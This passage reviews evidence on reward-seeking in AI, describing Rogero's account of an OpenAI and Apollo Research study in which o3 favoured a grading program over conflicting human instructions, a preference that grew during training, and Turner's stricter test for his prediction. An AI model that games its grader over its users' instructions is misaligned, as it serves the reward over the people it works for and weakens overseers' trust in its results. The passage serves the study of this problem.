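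The strongest recent evidence of reward-seeking that Rogero reviews comes from a July 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models. They gave OpenAI's model o3 different beliefs about what its users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward. When human instructions conflicted with the grader, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and this preference grew during training. This is hard to explain if training had taught o3 to care only about the tasks people set.

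Turner has set a stricter test for his prediction. It requires showing that ordinary reward training produced a system that chooses reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and that also tries to influence the reward signal itself. As Rogero describes the study, o3 tried to satisfy the grader but not to take control of it.
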